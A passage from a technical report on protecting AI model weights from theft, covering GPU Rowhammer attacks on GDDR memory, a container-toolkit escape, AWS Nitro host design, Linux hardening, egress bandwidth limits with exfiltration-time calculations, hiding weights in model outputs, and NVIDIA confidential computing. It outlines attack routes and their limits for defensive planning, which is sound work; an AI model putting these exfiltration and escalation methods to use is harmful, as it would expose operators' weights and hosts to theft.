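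The IOMMU worked as intended, and the weakness was in the driver. The team found dozens of places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it. The same attack on the driver worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, though the team simulated the bit flips on both because it couldn't cause real ones. An attacker who finds another way to control a GPU's page tables might be able to reach the host through the same driver flaws.

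The host attack assumes that the attacker already knows where the kernel keeps certain data, which other known techniques can reveal. It also leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it, so the victim's model would stop and the operator might investigate. By then, the attacker could have copied the weights or used root access to read the page cache.

### Other attacks and the limits of error correction

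Two other groups published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in 2026. Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that both gave an unprivileged program access to the host's memory, but only with the IOMMU turned off. GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card.

None of these attacks worked with ECC on. ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the GPU correct one wrong bit and detect two. After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on. The advice covered workstation and data-center products from several generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

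On cards with GDDR memory, ECC uses 6.25 percent of the memory (3 GB on an A6000) and can slow the GPU by up to 10 percent. In the worst case, an operator with 100 cards would need about 11 more to do the same work, which helps explain why some providers leave ECC off.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., August 2026) showed that ECC was not enough protection either. The researchers, several of whom worked on GPUBreach, found a way to activate the attacking rows much more often than the decoy rows. The table compares the number of bit flips with ECC off.

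| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | Most serious result | Worked with IOMMU on | Worked with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged weights | Not relevant | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Root on the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root on the host | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to host RAM | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root on the host | Yes | Yes |

With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. The ECC circuit can treat three wrong bits as a single error, "correct" a fourth bit, and let the program continue with bad data. Lin and colleagues found one such error on an A6000 with ECC on and used it to gain root on the host despite the IOMMU.

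They also found 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct. The GPU shuts down after such an error, but programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds. That was long enough for an attacker to gain root if the IOMMU was off, as it often is by default on Ubuntu.

Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. Of the four types of card they used, Lin and colleagues gained root with ECC on only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three did not let them turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) instead reports that the attack did so on all four. The attacker was alone on the card, which made its memory layout predictable. Nobody seems to have shown that GPUThor can steal a neighbor's weights from a shared GPU with ECC on.

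### Data-center GPUs and NVIDIA's response

None of these studies caused bit flips on a GPU with HBM. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on the A30, which has HBM2. GPUThor also found none on several newer cards with GDDR6.

This is encouraging but doesn't prove that these GPUs are safe. Lin and colleagues designed their attack around the defenses in one generation of GDDR6 cards, and other memory may need a different pattern. They tested only 1 GB on each of the other cards. Newer HBM corrects errors inside the chip, but attacks on ordinary computers' main memory have already defeated that kind of protection.

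NVIDIA published new guidance on August 21, 2026. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-center products where security matters most, and reviewing which users share a GPU. OSG warns that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem.

A driver update could still block parts of the attack. The Toronto team suggests that the driver keep page tables away from users' data, which would make it much harder to reach other users' memory, and check every value it receives from the GPU, which would protect the host. Stopping the bit flips themselves would require stronger error correction or better defenses in future memory chips.

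Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, since an attacker would normally cause many of these while looking for the rare double and triple flips. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, so administrators would have to check it often. The team plans to release its code on November 15, 2026, which will make the attack easier for others to repeat.

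### Escaping from a container

A customer can also reach the host through a software flaw, without any bit flips. Containers on the same machine share one Linux kernel, so they separate customers less strongly than virtual machines do. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU.

In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the toolkit that it named NVIDIAScape. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a setup program on the host as root. This program accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files that the customer supplies. Some of these settings tell Linux what code to load, so a malicious image could make the setup program run the attacker's code as root.

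The attacker would then have the administrator access described earlier, including to other customers' weights on that host. The attack works with any type of GPU memory and doesn't require a search for weak cells. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters.

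Operators can install this fix quickly, whereas cards that are vulnerable to Rowhammer stay vulnerable until operators replace them. But the toolkit is complex software that runs as root, and researchers could find another flaw in it. Wiz recommends that operators use a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, in addition to containers.

### When customers can share hardware

Whether sharing is safe depends mainly on what the customers have in common.

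| Arrangement | Known risk to a neighbor's weights | Suitable for valuable weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Containers sharing a GDDR6 GPU, ECC off | GPUBreach can read all GPU memory on a vulnerable card | No |
| Containers sharing a GDDR6 GPU, ECC on | GPUThor gained root, though with the attacker alone on the card | No |
| Containers on one host, each with its own GPU | A container escape or an attack on the driver exposes the whole host | Only if the customers trust each other |
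| Virtual machines sharing an HBM GPU through MIG | Slow leaks that need a program inside the victim's partition; Rowhammer untested | Perhaps, with some remaining risk |
| Virtual machines on one host, each with its own GPU | An attacker would need a flaw in the hypervisor or hardware | Usually |
| A separate host for each customer | No neighbor on the machine | Yes |

The fifth arrangement is much safer than the third because the IOMMU can limit each GPU to the memory of its own virtual machine. A customer who repeated GPUBreach there would gain root inside a virtual machine they already control.

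Separate hosts cost more, especially for a customer whose model uses only part of a GPU. Sharing a GPU may be a reasonable way to save money on a small public model. A company whose private model fills eight GPUs gains little from sharing the machine, so it has few reasons to accept the risk.

People who only send prompts to a model can't carry out these attacks, because they can't run their own programs on the GPU. The risk exists if the service also runs code for its users, as many AI agents do. An operator can avoid this risk by running that code on hosts that never hold the weights.

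## Hardening the host: AWS Nitro and Anthropic's egress limits

Most of the attacks described so far start or end with administrator access to a host. A cloud provider can reduce this danger by building hosts that give its own staff no administrator account. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its version the Nitro System. According to AWS (2024), every type of server it has added to its main rental service since the beginning of 2018 uses Nitro.

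### How Nitro divides a server

On a traditional cloud host, customers' virtual machines share the CPUs with a hypervisor and a privileged management machine. On AWS's older hosts, this machine was called Dom0 and ran the software behind each customer's virtual disks and network connections. Anyone who could log in to it had broad control of the host. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* explains that AWS gradually moved Dom0's work to separate hardware, and that the C5 servers of 2017 were the first without Dom0.

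Most of that work now takes place on Nitro Cards, small computers with their own processors and firmware that connect to the main board over PCIe. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards encrypt the data on drives and much of the network traffic. The keys exist in plaintext only in the cards' memory, where neither AWS staff nor programs on the main CPUs can read them. An intruder with root in a customer's virtual machine therefore can't take the drive's key from RAM the way the cold boot researchers did on laptops, but can still read the files, because the card decrypts them before passing them to the virtual machine.

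One of the cards, the Nitro Controller, is the only connection between the server and AWS's management systems. It also checks the server's firmware at startup. The Nitro Security Chip, on the main board, keeps the CPUs from starting until this check is complete and later controls any attempt to change the firmware. Otherwise, a customer who rents a whole server without a hypervisor could leave altered firmware behind for the next customer. If the server has a remote-maintenance controller, the chip also sits between it and the CPU, so AWS can block that route into the machine.

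The Nitro Hypervisor divides the CPUs and RAM among the virtual machines and assigns them devices such as GPUs. AWS left out almost everything else, including a command line, network software and device drivers. Someone who exploited a flaw in the hypervisor would therefore have no network connection there to send out a customer's weights.

AWS staff maintain the hosts through a limited set of commands. The Nitro Controller authenticates each command, checks it against the employee's permissions and logs it. According to AWS, none of the commands gives access to customer data. The Nitro components never start a connection themselves, and even logs are sent only when the management systems request them from the Controller. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that any attempt at an outgoing connection is therefore a sign of a bug or an intrusion, and triggers an alarm.

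### What AWS promises and what outsiders checked

AWS has written these restrictions into its contract with customers, which states that staff have no technical means to "read, copy, extract, modify, or otherwise access" customers' content on a Nitro server or on an encrypted drive attached to one (AWS, 2023). AWS says the protection also applies to data that customers send to GPUs and AI chips (AWSInsider, 2024). The contract is weaker for Outposts, the servers that AWS installs in a customer's own building, because the terms AWS updated in May 2026 exclude any commitment there that depends on AWS's physical security.

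AWS paid the security company NCC Group to review the design in early 2023. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists the seven claims that NCC Group examined:

1. AWS employees can't log in to the host.
2. The maintenance commands can't reach customer content.
3. Employees can't read customer content on the host's own drives or on encrypted network drives.
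4. Employees can't read encrypted network traffic.
5. The maintenance commands always require authentication and authorization.
6. The system always logs the use of these commands.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software, which employees can't install directly.

*Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of the review, concludes that the design fully supports all seven security claims. Redford and Kuan interviewed AWS engineers and read internal documents, but did no hands-on testing and did not check whether the software matches the design. They left out the hypervisor, the cards and their firmware, the wider management systems, and physical security. The review is therefore good evidence about the design but weak evidence about the running system.

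AWS has since produced stronger evidence for one part of the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to the memory of virtual machines, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. AWS used formal verification, a mathematical proof about every possible state of a program, to show that no unauthorized party can read a virtual machine's private data. The proof covers the functions that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The component runs on servers with Graviton5, a processor that AWS designs. The proof doesn't cover the P4, P5, G5 and G6 GPU servers that AWS named in 2024, because they use Intel or AMD processors.

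Customers still have to trust AWS as a company, because AWS signs the hypervisor and can replace it while their virtual machines are running. The design protects weights well against one dishonest employee or a stolen staff account, but less well against a decision by AWS itself or a government order. Confidential virtual machines are meant to reduce this dependence.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has processed AI requests from Apple devices since 2024, also has no remote login. Apple publishes the servers' software for researchers to inspect, and a user's device sends its request only to a server that can prove it runs a published version. Nitro customers can't check the hypervisor this way. But Apple designed its system to protect users' requests, and other companies can't run their own models on it.

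Nitro leaves the customer's own administrators with root access to their virtual machine. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that customers with very sensitive data build a system image that keeps their staff out too. A key service can then release the checkpoint's key only to a server that proves it started from this image. AWS also offers Nitro Enclaves, separate environments that share no memory or CPU cores with the main virtual machine. Enclaves can't use a GPU, so they are better for protecting keys than for running a large model.

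### Hardening an ordinary Linux host

Operators with their own servers can get some of the same protection from kernel lockdown, a Linux feature that stops root from changing the running kernel. It blocks the physical-memory interface that Naskar used on the Jetson and stops root from switching to an unsigned kernel. Its stricter mode also blocks tools that read kernel memory.

The kernel can also refuse to load drivers and other modules that lack an approved signature. This would stop the modified NVIDIA driver that Zhang and colleagues used to copy GPU memory. But NVIDIA's driver comes separately from the kernel, and many operators sign it themselves. If they keep the signing key on the host, root can sign a modified driver too. An attacker might also load an older driver with a valid signature and a known flaw.

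Lockdown and module signing protect the kernel but not the programs running on it, so root can still use a debugger on the serving program. Another Linux setting stops programs from debugging one another, even as root, and can't be turned off without restarting the host. It also blocks the interfaces that copy a program's memory without pausing it.

However, a root user has simpler methods, such as opening the decrypted weights file or restarting the serving program with an altered library that copies the weights as they load. To prevent this, operators can allow only signed programs to run and remove interactive logins so that nobody uses root directly. They can also use a minimal system image that contains only the software the host needs.

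| Measure | What it blocks | What it doesn't block |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel lockdown | Root reading physical memory or starting an unsigned kernel | Root reading the weights file |
| Signed modules | A modified GPU driver | A flaw in a genuine driver |
| No debugging | Root reading the serving program's memory | Root restarting the program with altered code |
| Minimal image | Use of tools already on the host | Tools that the intruder brings |
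| No interactive login | Stolen passwords and curious staff | A malicious software update |
| Two-person approval | One dishonest employee or one stolen account | Two accomplices, or a reviewer who misses the problem |
| Separate management network | An intruder on the serving network reaching the remote-maintenance controllers | An intruder on an administrator's computer |

The first three measures depend on each other. Without signed modules, root could load a module that turns off the debugging restriction. Removing logins also does little if updates arrive without review, since attackers can then reach machines without logging in, as the Trivy attackers did.

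### What operators lose

AWS gives up some ability to debug Nitro hosts, so in rare cases its engineers have to work with the customer to reproduce a subtle problem on separate test hardware instead of debugging it where it happens. AWS says this is better for customers, but a company with a few hundred servers may not have spare hardware or be able to reproduce the fault.

Operators of Linux hosts also lose tools they use every day. Engineers use profilers, which measure where a program spends its time, to find out why a model is slow, and some profilers need access that lockdown's stricter mode blocks. Security software often watches for intruders by reading other programs' memory, which the debugging restriction would prevent. That software usually runs as root, which makes it a useful target for attackers. Operators could instead choose a fixed set of measurements in advance and let only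 those leave the host, but then engineers couldn't collect other measurements from a host that is already misbehaving.

Training clusters are harder to lock down than serving hosts. Researchers change their code constantly, and requiring a second approval for each change would slow them down. Large runs also fail often, and without logins, software has to find and replace the faulty host. This is feasible for hardware failures but less so for unfamiliar bugs. Serving hosts run the same program for weeks, so operators can lock them down first.

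### What a kernel or driver flaw undoes

The Linux kernel enforces lockdown, module signatures and the debugging restriction, so an attacker who gets code running inside the kernel can turn them off and read the weights in RAM or, through the GPU driver, in HBM.

GPUBreach came close to this. It exploited flaws in NVIDIA's genuine driver, which runs inside the kernel and would pass any signature check. A minimal image reduces the code that could contain such flaws, but a GPU server still needs a GPU driver. The same is true inside a virtual machine on Nitro, where a driver flaw could expose the customer's own weights but not those of other customers, because the hypervisor and the Nitro cards stay outside the attacker's control.

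Some measures still work when the kernel is compromised because they run on other machines. These include the separate management network and any limits on how fast data can leave the network that switches or other network equipment enforce.

### Anthropic's limit on outgoing traffic

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the security safeguards protect weights against attackers other than governments. The measures include two-person authorization, controls on changes and on staff computers' software, and limits on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data leaves the company's network.

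These limits make the weights' size an advantage for the defender, because 1 TB takes time to send. Unusual bandwidth use can reveal the theft, and Anthropic says its systems can then block the traffic. In 2025, it expected to lower the limits over time, with the goal of making it very hard for a thief to finish before being noticed, even after deeply compromising its systems.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the egress rates it allows. In its 2026 account of the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic wrote that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible and that it had been improving the safeguards since May 2025, but outsiders can't tell from this how close the limits have come to the goal. Anthropic also reports that, as a side benefit, setting limits forced it to work out how data leaves its systems.

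For a checkpoint of *S* bytes that a thief has compressed by a factor *r*, a connection limited to *B* bits per second needs this many seconds:

$$t = \frac{8S}{rB}$$

Transferring 1 TB without compression at 10 gigabits per second takes 8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table also lists times for a copy compressed to a tenth of the size.

| Outgoing limit | 1 TB | 100 GB after tenfold compression |
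|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 9.3 days |

The delay helps only if someone notices the theft. A thief sending at 10 megabits per second for a year would move about 39 TB, or 39 copies of the example model. If the operator caught the thief after two days, the thief would have taken about 216 GB, roughly a fifth of the uncompressed checkpoint.

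### Compression and ordinary traffic

The operator also has to plan for the smallest copy worth stealing. Storing the 1 TB example at half a byte per weight, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, would halve all the times in the table's first column. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats stronger compression as a serious threat. Operators compress models to make them run quickly, but a thief can use a method that takes days to reverse, because the copy only has to be unpacked once.

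If the operator needs a week to detect an intruder and a thief can compress a 1 TB model tenfold, the egress limit would have to be below about 1.3 megabits per second. A single host serving a text model could stay within that limit. Assuming it produced 10,000 tokens per second at about four bytes each, its answers would take up only 0.32 megabits per second. But a hundred such hosts would need 32 megabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would move 1 TB in less than three days. Images and video would need far more bandwidth.

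*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that operators compress answers before sending them, since text compresses much better than weights do. An operator can then set a lower limit on outgoing traffic without turning users away. The paper also proposes that the most capable models send only short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. This would greatly reduce outgoing traffic, but the user would depend partly on the weaker model.

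Where the limit applies matters as much as the rate. If only the company's internet connection had a limit, an intruder could move the weights to another internal server that legitimately sends large files out. The study of aggressive compression therefore also recommends limits between internal systems, and running the language model on different servers from those that assemble the final output, such as images. These limits are compatible with loading the weights, because a host needs to receive 1 TB but send very little, so operators can leave incoming traffic fast.

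*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defending AI companies against the most capable state attackers, calls for hardware to enforce the cap on the rate at which data leaves the area that holds the weights, so that the cap would hold even if monitoring failed. To stay within it, operators could move systems that use a lot of data inside the protected area, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning from outgoing answers. The standard also calls for counting total traffic, which would catch a thief who stays below the permitted rate for months.

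### Slow leaks, stolen keys and physical media

An intruder who controls the serving program could hide the weights in normal answers. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the intruder could encode a few bits by picking among them. At one bit per token, the example model would need 8 trillion tokens. One host producing 10,000 tokens per second would take about 25 years, and a hundred hosts about three months. If the intruder had to buy those answers as an ordinary customer, they would cost $80 million at an assumed $10 per million tokens. Tenfold compression would cut both the time and the cost to a tenth, so this route isn't impossible for a rich attacker, though a customer buying that much would attract attention.

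*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that operators rerun some requests on a separate machine and look for answers that the model was unlikely to have given. It also recommends that the network let a message out only if it matches an incoming request. A thief would then need outside accounts to send the requests, and identity checks on customers could expose the thief.

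Limits on outgoing traffic don't prevent the theft of the checkpoint's key and the storage credentials, so the operator also has to keep the storage service behind the same limit or make it refuse outside connections.

A thief inside the building can copy the weights without using the network. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, and an external drive that writes 1 GB per second could copy that much in about 17 minutes. Operators can disable USB ports, including the virtual drives that remote-maintenance controllers provide, and require two people in the server room. Removal of a server's own drives is less of a concern if the operator encrypts them and keeps the keys elsewhere, as Nitro does in its cards.

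## Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

Protecting weights on a host built like Nitro still requires trusting whoever controls the hypervisor, and on a hardened Linux host it requires trusting the kernel. Confidential computing is meant to remove both requirements. The CPU and GPU block the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators from accessing the memory that holds the weights, and give the owner of the weights signed evidence that this protection is on. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100, part of its Hopper generation, and also supports it in the next generation, Blackwell.

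An NVIDIA GPU can't provide confidential computing alone. The serving program must also run in a confidential virtual machine, which needs a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA connects the GPU to such a machine. The team, from IBM and Ohio State University, had to infer much of the design by experiment because NVIDIA publishes only an outline and keeps most of the software closed.

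### How the weights reach the GPU

Loading a model in confidential mode takes eight steps:

1. An administrator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU wipes its memory and then starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it.
3. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. The hypervisor can watch this exchange but can't work out the secret. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from it, and 32 of these protect large copies between CPU and GPU.
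4. The CPU and GPU each produce a signed report of the firmware and software they are running, and a program called a verifier checks both.
5. If the reports are correct, a key service releases the checkpoint's decryption key to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine downloads the checkpoint and decrypts it in its own RAM. The CPU encrypts everything it writes there, so the memory chips hold ciphertext.
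7. The GPU can't read this private RAM by DMA. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the weights again, with one of the keys from step 3, and places them in a bounce buffer, a part of RAM that the GPU and the host can both read.
8. The GPU copies the ciphertext over PCIe, decrypts it and stores the weights in its protected region, which takes up most of its memory.

For steps 7 and 8, NVIDIA uses AES-GCM, which encrypts in the same counter mode as Tessera and adds a short tag computed from the data and the key. If someone alters the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. Both sides also count the messages. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that an attacker can't resend a recorded valid message, because the receiver's counter has already advanced.

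Encrypting too much data with one key gradually weakens this kind of encryption, so the software should replace the keys from time to time. NVIDIA (2025) stated in its August release notes that Blackwell did not yet support this. The limitation hardly matters for loading, because 125 GB is only about 8 billion AES blocks. A virtual machine that runs for months sends much more data, but its operator could restart it to get new keys.

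These steps stop several of the attacks described earlier. A PCIe analyzer captures only ciphertext, and so does a hypervisor that copies the virtual machine's private RAM. But the virtual machine's root user can still read the weights, and a program that crashes inside the virtual machine can leave them in a core dump.

Blackwell also has hardware that would let the GPU read the private RAM directly while the PCIe hardware encrypts the link, so the virtual machine would not have to encrypt the weights a second time. The CPU and any switches between it and the GPU must support this. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both generations, and that Linux gained its first support for direct access in February 2026.

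### What attestation proves

Attestation is the signed report in step 4. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacturing. When the GPU starts, it combines its built-in secret with hashes (short fingerprints) of its firmware to create a second key, which signs the report, so different firmware would produce a different signing key.

Gu and colleagues describe three checks that the verifier makes. It follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. Then it compares up to 64 measurements in the report, each a hash of some part of the firmware or configuration, with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version.

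A genuine GPU does not protect the weights if the virtual machine runs an altered loader that copies them elsewhere. The key service therefore also needs the CPU's report, which covers the software in the virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), the company's attestation service can check the evidence from both the CPU and the GPU before the owner releases a decryption key.

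The driver normally refuses to run work until the user or the verifier marks the GPU as ready. However, NVIDIA's release notes list a flaw in this safeguard that causes a GPU in developer mode, which leaves some debugging features on, to start already marked as ready. Attestation fails in that mode, so an operator who checks the report will notice, but one who relies on the ready mark will not.

Attestation shows that the software matches an expected version, but that version may still have flaws. If an intruder breaks into the virtual machine, the GPU treats the intruder as its legitimate user. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, and fixing these weaknesses requires prompt firmware updates. The owner also has to trust NVIDIA, which issues the certificates and the reference values. The CPU's signing keys have to stay secret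 too, which the physical attack TEE.fail has called into question.

### The register firewall and disabled debugging

On an ordinary server, host administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers over PCIe and reach its memory through the 1 MB window described earlier. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks access to the protected region through that window and hides most of the registers.

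Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every 4-byte field in an H100's 16 MB control area, about 4.2 million fields, with confidential mode off and then on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With confidential computing mode on, 1,042 fields still returned values. The host needs a few registers to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA does not document what all of the fields contain, and the team asked NVIDIA to explain them. There is no evidence that any of the fields reveals weights.

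Once a program on the GPU has used the protected region, the hardware also stops it from accessing memory outside the region. Only the GPU's copy engines and a few security processors can move data out, and the copy engines encrypt it first. A malicious program on the GPU therefore can't simply write the weights to memory the host can read.

Confidential mode also turns off several diagnostic tools. Nertney and Mandakolathur list JTAG, a hardware debugging connection, and GPU performance counters, since an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. The server's remote-maintenance controller can still check the GPU's health but can't reach customers' data. Engineers who need the counters can use developer mode, but not for private weights.

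Other restrictions block exposure routes described in earlier sections. According to NVIDIA's release notes, confidential mode does not work with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, or with the Multi-Process Service, one of the two ways of sharing a GPU in the GPUBreach attack. Each GPU is assigned to a single virtual machine, so customers do not share one.

### Is GPU memory encrypted?

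Sources disagree about whether confidential mode leaves the weights in the GPU's main memory as plaintext.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which studies the cost of confidential computing, and Jain and colleagues both report that the Hopper H100 does not encrypt HBM. The GPU only controls who can read that memory.

Two papers disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the B100, an early Blackwell GPU, introduced encryption of both HBM and the NVLink connections between GPUs. This was not tested because no cloud provider offered a B100 in confidential mode at the time. Jain and colleagues write that HBM holds plaintext on both Hopper and Blackwell, but they did not test it either.

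NVIDIA's documents support Jain and colleagues. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVLink encryption as a difference between Blackwell and Hopper, but don't mention HBM encryption. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card, encrypts traffic to its "external video memory", but make no such statement about the B200. This makes sense because the RTX PRO 6000's GDDR chips are on the circuit board, where an attacker could probe the wiring, while the B200's HBM is inside the GPU package.

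Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted in the B200's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But they did not check any security property, and their detailed list of what the system encrypts omits HBM. They measured no slowdown in HBM, which could mean that the memory is unencrypted or that the hardware encrypts it fast enough to cause no visible delay.

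The B200 therefore very probably keeps weights in HBM as plaintext behind access controls. The table gives the position for each type of GPU.

| GPU | Weights in GPU memory | Connections between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Plaintext, with access control | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell with HBM (B200, B300) | Very probably plaintext, with access control | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
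| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell server card | Encrypted between the GPU and its memory chips | Only one GPU per virtual machine as of August 2025 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (72 GPUs in a rack) | Protected, but NVIDIA does not specify encryption | Inside the protected area |

For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. The document lists GPU memory among what the rack protects, which could mean either encryption or access control.

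Plaintext in HBM is hard for an attacker to read. The firewall blocks ordinary software on the host, and a physical attacker would have to open the GPU package to reach the wiring, which Gu and colleagues say would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from confidential mode's threat model.

The connections between GPUs are easier to reach, and they matter because a 1 TB model needs several GPUs. Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. According to NVIDIA, attestation in this mode covers the four switches as well as the eight GPUs, so the owner can check the switches' configuration. An attacker who recorded NVLink traffic would mostly get intermediate results rather than weights. With enough of these results, they might be able to calculate some weights, as with the unencrypted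 inputs and outputs in Tessera.

According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink at nearly full speed. NVIDIA's August 2025 software allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, so customers could not use this feature yet. A user in the thread later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the version 590 driver.

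### Weak points in the design

Gu and colleagues also examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and an H100. They found several places where the host could see or change information about the traffic, but they don't report reading any weights.

The driver controls the GPU by writing commands to a shared part of RAM. It encrypts the contents of each command but not the headers, which hold sequence numbers and the current position in the queue. A malicious hypervisor could therefore see when the driver sends commands. It could also change the queue position to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them.

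The team recorded 4,394 small transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor during the life of a virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took much longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could estimate a transfer's size from its timing. This would not reveal the weights, but it might give hints about what the GPU is doing.

Another weakness is in how the GPU wipes its memory after use. The driver signs the wiping commands, so the host can't alter them without the GPU detecting it. But the signal that marks the end of each wipe is unprotected, so the host could tamper with it. The team does not show that an attacker could recover leftover data this way. They recommend better protection for the signals and headers, and timing that does not depend on the size of a transfer.

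The team could not fully examine the route that the weights themselves take, because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, handles these copies and the relevant parts are closed-source. They saw CUDA collect the keys for encrypted copies and concluded that it must use them for the weights, but marked the route's security as unknown.

In performance tests, Asad and Grunseid monitored the encryption library in the virtual machine while copying 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the CPU. The library decrypted 8.44 GiB, so nearly all the data must have crossed the bus encrypted. The test copied data in the opposite direction from loading and used a newer GPU, but the result makes it unlikely that CUDA sends large copies in plaintext.

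### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same work with confidential mode on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Confidential mode added time to communication but did not slow the calculations themselves.

One is the start of each GPU program. The CPU has to send an encrypted command, which raised the time per launch from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. If a model needs *n* launches for each step of writing its answers, the step takes longer by roughly

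$$\Delta t \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

The serving program vLLM made about 185 launches per step, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28. Each step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay cut vLLM's tokens per second by a third. The test handled only eight requests at a time, and the same delay would matter less if more requests shared each step. Serving programs can avoid most of the delay by recording the sequence of launches and replaying it with one command.

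Encrypting NVLink also reduced bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 percent. Better software can't recover the lost bandwidth, but an operator can limit the effect by splitting the model across fewer GPUs.

| Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, with improved software | Under 1% |
| Serving on four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 1.5% |
| Serving on eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
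| Serving on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Serving on one GPU, with unmodified software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11% to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The serving figures measure lost throughput, and the training figures measure extra time per step. The paper's summary gives 10 to 13 percent for training, which leaves out the 8-bit result. The paper recommends 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

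The worst serving result came from SGLang, another serving program. It normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the program had to wait for the copy, so the GPU sat idle between steps. Moving the copy to a separate thread fixed this. An operator with 100 servers would need about three more to make up for a 3 percent loss, and about 54 more for a 35 percent loss.

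NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion weights on the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, using 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, with an average loss of about 3.9 percent. The company's headline figure is 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations lost 2 percent or less.

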